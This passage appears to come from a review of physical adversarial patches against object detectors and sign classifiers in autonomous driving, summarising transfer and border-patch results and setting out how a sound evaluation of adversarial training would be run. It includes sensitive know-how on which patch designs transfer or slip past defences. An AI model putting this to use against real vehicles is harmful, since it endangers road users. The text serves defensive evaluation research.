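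Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised one patch against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together, then tested it on SSD, a detector they had not used to make the patch. SSD's average precision was 56.2 with a patch of random noise and 32.1 with theirs. An older patch made for YOLOv5 alone reduced it to 37.5, so most of the drop did not depend on using two detectors. For their tests with printed patches, they give example images but no success rates.

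Ji and colleagues put their patch around the border of a sign, where it covers less than 10% of the image and leaves the symbol readable. In digital tests on four classifiers, the attack succeeded 80% to 92% of the time, but these are the highest rates reached during its training, so they are somewhat optimistic. For the physical test, the group photographed A4 prints with a phone and cropped the pictures, which makes the attack much easier than it would be against a passing car.

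A thin ring looks quite different from the rectangles that DOA uses in training, and Ji and colleagues attacked only classifiers without adversarial training. It is therefore unknown whether training with rectangles would stop a border attack.

### What a sound evaluation would contain

A convincing test of adversarial training or adversarial pre-training would compare two copies of one detector that differ only in that training. Both would run in a research vehicle with the same tracker, sign memory and braking rules. The car would approach both clean and attacked signs, so that the researchers could subtract the rate of misses on clean signs from the rate on attacked ones.

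The attacker should know the whole system and optimise a new pattern against each copy. Attacks that hide an object should aim for a long run of missed detections before the car reaches its braking distance, rather than a high average miss rate over all frames. The researchers should also use attacks that neither copy was trained on, such as border patches, see-through overlays or clothing.

Testers should print the final patterns and fix them to real objects. The car should approach these objects at ordinary street speeds, by day and at night. The main results would be how often the car stops in time and how often it displays the right speed limit.

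False alarms need a separate test, in which the car drives long distances on ordinary roads and also passes walls and advertisements with patches on them. Sign memory makes this especially important. If a hardened detector reports a false sign in 10% of segments, the chance of at least one false sign over five independent segments is

$$1-0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

The more approaches a test includes without a successful attack, the stronger the evidence for the defence. If an attack never succeeds in three approaches, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. With ten approaches, as in the SysAdv simulations, the limit is 26%. To show that the true rate is below 5%, researchers would need 59 approaches without a success. Wang, Xie and colleagues needed just over two hours for 42 approaches, so 59 would take roughly three hours for one pattern under one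 set of conditions.

Training runs also vary, so the researchers should train several networks with each method and attack each network separately. Testing them all on the road would be expensive, but they could compare all the networks on recorded approaches and then test the weakest hardened one on the track.
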